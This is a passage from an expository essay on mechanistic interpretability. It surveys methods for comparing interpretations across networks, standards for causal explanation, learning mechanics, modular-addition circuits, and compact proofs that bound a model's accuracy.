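This is reasonable for explanations that predict the same result for every intervention, such as two formulas that differ only in which state counts as true. It is less reasonable for "*a* + *b* first" and "*b* + *c* first". If each names a definite group of neurons, they predict different results for the same swap, and a researcher who relied on the wrong one would predict the network's answer incorrectly.

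Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a way to say which explanations belong together. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate whether two models share an interpretation, they make variants of each by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task. They then ask whether a model's internal representations are at least as similar to those of its own variant as to those of the other model. Each round involves two such comparisons, one for each model, and the score is

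$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of rounds and $s$ is the number of comparisons that favour the model's own variant. If 100 of the 200 comparisons in 100 rounds do so, similarity can't distinguish the two models and the score is 1. If all 200 do, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the score on small transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, but pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged only 0.01, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

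They then used sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi to compare GPT-2 and Pythia models of different sizes. Earlier studies had found that each family uses much the same circuit at every size and the two families' circuits differ. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 for models in the same family, compared with 0.13 for models from different families. However, two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. If this holds up, researchers could explain how a 160-million-parameter model does the task and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion parameters.

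The method still faces the problem of identifiability. To make variants of a language model, Sun and Toneva changed components outside its known circuit. If a model has many adequate circuits, choosing a different one would produce different variants and possibly a different score. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's predictions with how it identifies parts of speech, its predictions of closing brackets and end-of-sentence punctuation scored higher than its predictions in general. That suggests these predictions draw on some of the same grammatical processing, but researchers would also have to work out what that processing is.

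## What would make the result a theory of learned computation

A theory of learned computation would consist of general statements from which someone could derive what a model does in cases that weren't used to write them. An explanation can match a model at every step and still cover only one behaviour. Astronomers had star catalogues, telescopes and records of particular comets before Newton's laws allowed them to calculate the path of a comet they had never seen. Similarly, an SAE's dictionary is a catalogue, the attribution graph for the Dallas prompt is a case study, and parameter decomposition is a method.

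Researchers do not agree on how to tell whether they have a theory of learned computation. Sun and Toneva point out that the field lacks even a precise notion of a valid interpretation. But several recent papers propose standards that overlap enough to suggest some tests.

### From information to mechanism

A probe may show that a model's activations contain the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers would still have to establish before claiming to know the mechanism. Many of its examples come from neuroscience, which faced the same problem earlier.

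A probe can find information in a model that the model doesn't use. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only part of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore set two requirements beyond a successful probe for calling a pattern of activity a representation. The model must use the information, and copying the pattern into another input must make the model treat that input as having the property the probe detected. If a pattern represents a plural subject, copying it into a sentence about one chef should make the model write "sing" instead of "sings".

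Even an intervention that changes the output may not reveal what a component does. When researchers temporarily silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, yet birds with permanent damage there recover. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits. In language models, later components can partly make up for a missing attention head.

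Suppose removing a component makes the model write "the chefs sings". The component might store whether the subject is singular or plural, or it might locate the subject so that another component can look this up. To tell these roles apart, a researcher could take the component's activity from a sentence with a plural subject and insert it into the model's processing of a sentence in which every noun is singular. The verb would become plural if the component stores number, but would stay singular if it stores location, because the noun at that location is still singular.

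Researchers who know what every component does still have to find out how the components depend on one another. Before a delayed movement, a motor area in both halves of a mouse's brain shows activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced this area in one half, its normal activity soon returned. When they silenced it in both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. This suggests that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Researchers can test features for interactions in the same way, by suppressing each one alone and then both together.

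The results may also show that researchers chose the wrong units. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithm behind a behaviour can stay fairly constant as models train and grow, even when the components that carry it out change. If so, a theory would do better to describe the algorithm than the components.

### Causes and laws

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation it seeks. The explanation must concern the model itself, not the larger system of prompts and tools around it. It must refer to things that exist in the model and trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. It must also be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong. They say little about falsifiability, but it excludes many claims, such as "this feature has to do with verbs", which is compatible with almost any result. A falsifiable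 claim would be that suppressing the feature will change "sings" to "sing".

Causal explanations differ from explanations by general laws, such as linguists' appeals to universal grammar. This distinction creates a difficulty for anyone who wants a grammar of features, because an attribution graph describes causes on only one prompt, and a law such as "verbs agree with their subjects" doesn't mention causes. A theory of learned computation would need general rules that also describe what happens inside the model.

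In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) look for a different kind of law, one that describes how networks learn. They see a theory emerging, which they call "learning mechanics", and want it to start from first principles and make quantitative predictions that experiments can check.

One of their examples concerns networks without nonlinearities. The smallest such network multiplies its input by one weight, $w_1$, and then by another, $w_2$. If the training steps are small enough, $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ never changes. If the weights start at 4 and 1, the difference between their squares stays at 15. If training then raises their product to 56, they must end at 8 and 7, whatever examples the network learned from.

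That law predicts the weights exactly, but nothing like it explains what a language model does with the word "Dallas". Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and expect a theory of learning to be too low-level to deal with meaning by itself. But it could explain why training produces a particular mechanism, and establish when the usual assumptions of interpretability hold, such as that complex computations are composed of simpler ones. Interpretability, which they consider still largely qualitative, would supply phenomena for the theory to explain. They list a formal definition of "feature" among the open problems.

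### Whether people could understand the theory

A correct theory might be too strange for anyone to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts alien if they matter to a model's computation but no explanation could make them comprehensible to people. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which gave Gauderis and colleagues some encouragement, is the conjecture that such concepts are not a serious obstacle. The strong form is that, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory, people could understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that has explanatory knowledge. The weak form is that they could understand most of it. Both forms apply only to intelligences within some limit of complexity that Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define.

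They argue that interpretability needs at least the weak form of the principle, because researchers can't explain a model whose main concepts they can't understand. But they offer no argument that the principle is true. The successes so far are poor evidence for it, because researchers usually choose behaviours they already understand, such as naming a state capital.

An explanation's quality also depends on its purpose. A rough account may be enough to steer a model but not to guarantee its safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that one can interpret a network only at a given level of precision, and that choosing how to measure precision is a judgement about what matters.

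### Five tests

These proposals and the comparison to grammar suggest five tests for a theory of learned computation. None of the papers proposes the full list.

1. Researchers fix the units before the test. Hu and colleagues ask them to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and to consider how far a result depends on the method of measurement. Fixing the units in advance goes a step further, and prevents anyone from adjusting the features until a rule fits.
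2. The theory states how the units combine. This corresponds to Hu and colleagues' step from roles to organisation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that an explanation should be detailed enough to run as a program.
3. The theory correctly predicts the effects of new combinations and new interventions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's demand for falsifiability and Simon and colleagues' demand for prediction both support this test. The emphasis on new combinations comes from the argument about systematicity.
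4. The same rule recurs in other models. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays constant across training runs, and Simon and colleagues regard behaviour that many systems share as a sign that a simple explanation exists.
5. The theory specifies where it fails. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be explicit about what it can't describe.

### Adding on a circle

The most favourable case is a small network trained on modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. Ten hours after 7 o'clock is 5 o'clock, because 17 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 12. The network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and must output the remainder of $a + b$ after division by a fixed number $n$.

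McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, review several years of competing explanations. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi fa/n$, using between three and eight values of the frequency $f$. The network then adds the angles of $a$ and $b$. The score of a possible answer $c$ depends on how well its angle matches the sum:

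$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_f \cos\frac{2\pi f(a+b-c)}{n}$$

This is the Fourier algorithm, which later researchers called the clock. It needs several frequencies because a single frequency barely separates neighbouring answers. With $n = 113$ and only frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. Adding frequency 40 raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers the next number's to 0.39. The highest wrong score is now 1.91, for numbers three away from the right answer, so the right answer's margin has grown from about 0.0015 to 0.09.

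Zhong and colleagues showed that different training settings can produce another circuit, called the pizza, which averages the positions of $a$ and $b$ instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 3 are at 30 and 90 degrees. The clock circuit adds these to get 120 degrees, the position of 4. The average of the two points lies at 60 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 120. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle, which has no angle. A clock circuit can still add 1 and 7 at this frequency, but a pizza circuit has to rely on other frequencies. Zhong and colleagues also found both circuits in a single network.

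Meanwhile, theoretical work on a simpler type of network found that these networks used every available frequency, about $n/2$ of them. It began to look as if the different types of network shared no algorithm.

### An algorithm general enough for both

McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks approximate a method based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result in number theory. To find 7 + 10 on a 12-hour clock, one can use the remainders of 17 after division by 3 and by 4, which are 2 and 1. The hours that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 are 1, 5 and 9. The answer is 5, the only hour in both of these sets, which mathematicians call cosets.

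This exact method doesn't work when $n$ is a prime number, such as 113, because $n$ then has no factors besides 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate cosets instead. For example, if $n$ is 7 and a neuron responds to $x$ with strength $\cos(2\pi \cdot 2x/7)$, its response is 1 for 0, about 0.6 for 3 and 4, and negative for every other number. The set {3, 0, 4} then acts as an approximate coset. Neurons with different frequencies and shifts pick out different sets, and together they give the right answer the most support.

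They also prove how many frequencies are enough. If the network has $m$ frequencies chosen at random, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n = 113$, a probability of 90% and $\delta = 0.1$, six frequencies are enough. Making $n$ ten times larger raises the number only to eight. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in clocks, pizzas and other networks for values of $n$ spanning several orders of magnitude, and the counts closely followed a logarithm, in line with the theorem.

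This work does well on most of the five tests. McCracken and colleagues state in advance the formula that a neuron's weights should follow, so only its frequency, shifts and output scale have to be read from the network. The rule of combination is explicit enough to program. Nanda and colleagues confirmed their version by removing parts of the network. The logarithm is a successful prediction about networks of new sizes. The theorem also partly accounts for failure, since it implies that a network with very few frequencies will barely separate right answers from wrong ones. McCracken and colleagues found networks with a single frequency, but only at the extremes of the training settings they tried.

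Recurrence is harder to judge. McCracken and colleagues report the same pattern in networks with one to four layers, several architectures and many random seeds. *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, a talk abstract, describes equivalent geometry in the hidden layers of hundreds of networks. But the unified account covers both clocks and pizzas partly because it doesn't specify whether a network adds angles or averages points, a difference that affects what happens to pairs like 1 and 7. The definition of an approximate coset even allows the set to include every number, so most of the account's content is in the formula for the neurons.

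For other operations, such as combining two ways of reordering a list, researchers have disagreed about which algorithm the networks learn. *Neural Networks Learn Representation Theory* reports that small networks consistently turn such operations into matrix multiplication. Stander and colleagues trained models under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. McCracken and colleagues regard those circuits as further examples of their own algorithm.

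### Explanations that guarantee accuracy

The early explanations of modular addition also had a gap. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the MLP computes the scores their algorithm requires. Zhong and colleagues described an MLP by going through every possible input, but their description was no shorter than the function they wanted to explain.

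A compact proof can expose such gaps. Researchers write a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of the network, and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this as a test for any causal explanation because it measures accuracy and simplicity together. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A good explanation should allow a much shorter calculation that still guarantees a high accuracy.

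Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on the even simpler task of naming the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so the number 40 gets roughly 40 times as much attention as 37.

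The table gives the average results for four of their 102 types of proof. An operation is one arithmetic step, and operation counts are rounded to powers of two.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| The division of the model into separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also how attention and copying work | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
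| The same, with a cruder estimate of errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Dividing the model into paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Even shorter proofs guarantee much less, although the models' actual accuracy is unchanged. The guarantee drops because the explanation treats small irregularities in the weights as noise, and the proof has to assume that this noise does as much harm as possible. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees were higher for models whose attention weights more closely matched the explanation's simple pattern. This supports using the guarantee as a measure of the explanation's faithfulness.

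Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, applied the method to networks that perform group operations, which include modular addition. In one version of their proof, the program checks that sets of neurons have the structure described in the explanation, builds idealised weights from that structure and calculates a bound on the real network's accuracy. Wu and colleagues show that, for a network with $m$ neurons and a group of $|G|$ elements, this takes on the order of $m|G|^2$ steps, while running the network on every pair of inputs takes about $|G|$ times as many.

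Their explanation held for a large fraction of the networks they trained. They could not get useful guarantees from earlier explanations alone. Comparing explanations by the guarantees they yield is stronger than asking which sounds more convincing. It also identifies the networks an explanation doesn't apply to, since their guarantees are low.

### Why this is harder for a large model

Mathematicians understood Fourier analysis and groups long before anyone trained a network on modular addition, so researchers could recognise the algorithm when they found it. Nobody has a comparable description of the function that predicts the next word of a text. Researchers can also check a modular addition network on every input, since $n = 113$ gives only 12,769 pairs of numbers. They can't do this for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens.

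The errors in an explanation may be a more serious obstacle. Working with a one-layer model, Gross and colleagues approximated each of several matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined. Their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't accumulate in a network. Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar problem in their adversarial tests.

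A worthless guarantee would not show that an explanation of a language model was false, because the worst case might never occur on real text. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might guarantee only typical behaviour. That would make the test easier to apply to large models, but the test would no longer rule out rare failures.

Simon and colleagues expect that a theory covering large language models will take considerable time to develop. They reply to sceptics that a theory of the parts can be useful before the whole is understood, citing rules for choosing training settings on a small model and transferring them to a large one. Those rules help engineers train models but don't explain what the models compute.

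### A mass of heuristics

There may be no compact theory to find. A language model might predict text with an enormous number of rough rules, each useful in some situations, and no algorithm behind them. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) claims that language models do even arithmetic this way, with a "bag of heuristics". For instance, it classifies one neuron partly by whether the result of a calculation lies between 4 and 6. If all of language worked this way, a complete explanation might be about as long as the list of weights. The table of virtual weights, which was larger than the model it described, is some evidence for this view.

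A collection of heuristics can still have a grammar. Grammars consist of simple checks, such as whether an article comes before its noun and whether a verb agrees with its subject. An acceptable sentence passes all of them. A language model can apply such checks by degree, lowering a word's logit for each rule the word breaks. Combining many heuristics this way should produce mostly additive effects, like those Ma and colleagues measured in later layers.

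Other heuristics apply only in certain contexts. French spelling rules apply to French text but not to English, so a model needs some way to determine which language's rules to use. It could select one set early on, or it could apply both sets and let later layers suppress the wrong one. In the extreme case, every training sentence is its own context, and the model has memorised the text. A model's heuristics can fall anywhere on a continuous range from a few universal rules to pure memorisation, and the size of its grammar depends on where they fall.

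In modular addition, unreliable circuits can combine into a reliable rule. A pizza circuit with one frequency fails on some pairs of numbers, but circuits with different frequencies fail on different pairs. Suppose nine circuits are each right two-thirds of the time and their errors are independent. A majority of them will be right about 86% of the time. If the right answer needs only a plurality, it will win even more often, because the wrong votes are spread over many numbers. Someone who examined only one circuit would find a poor heuristic and miss the one-line rule that combines all nine.

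The two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for 36 + 59 are also heuristics, but they cover many sums, and the model combines them in a way that people can describe.

These examples show that heuristics are compatible with a compact grammar, but they don't show that language models have such a grammar. Contexts can contain further contexts, and there could still be far too many for anyone to understand. In that case, researchers might find laws for the heuristics as a group, much as physicists describe a gas without following each molecule. Such laws would fit Simon and colleagues' idea of a theory, but researchers could not use them to derive the model's answer to a particular question.

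One way to decide between the two views would be to measure how many rules an explanation needs as it covers a wider range of text. If the number levels off, the rules are being reused and a grammar is possible, but if it keeps rising in proportion to the text, the explanation is becoming a list. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the number of subcomponents leveled off, but they varied the method's capacity, not the range of text.
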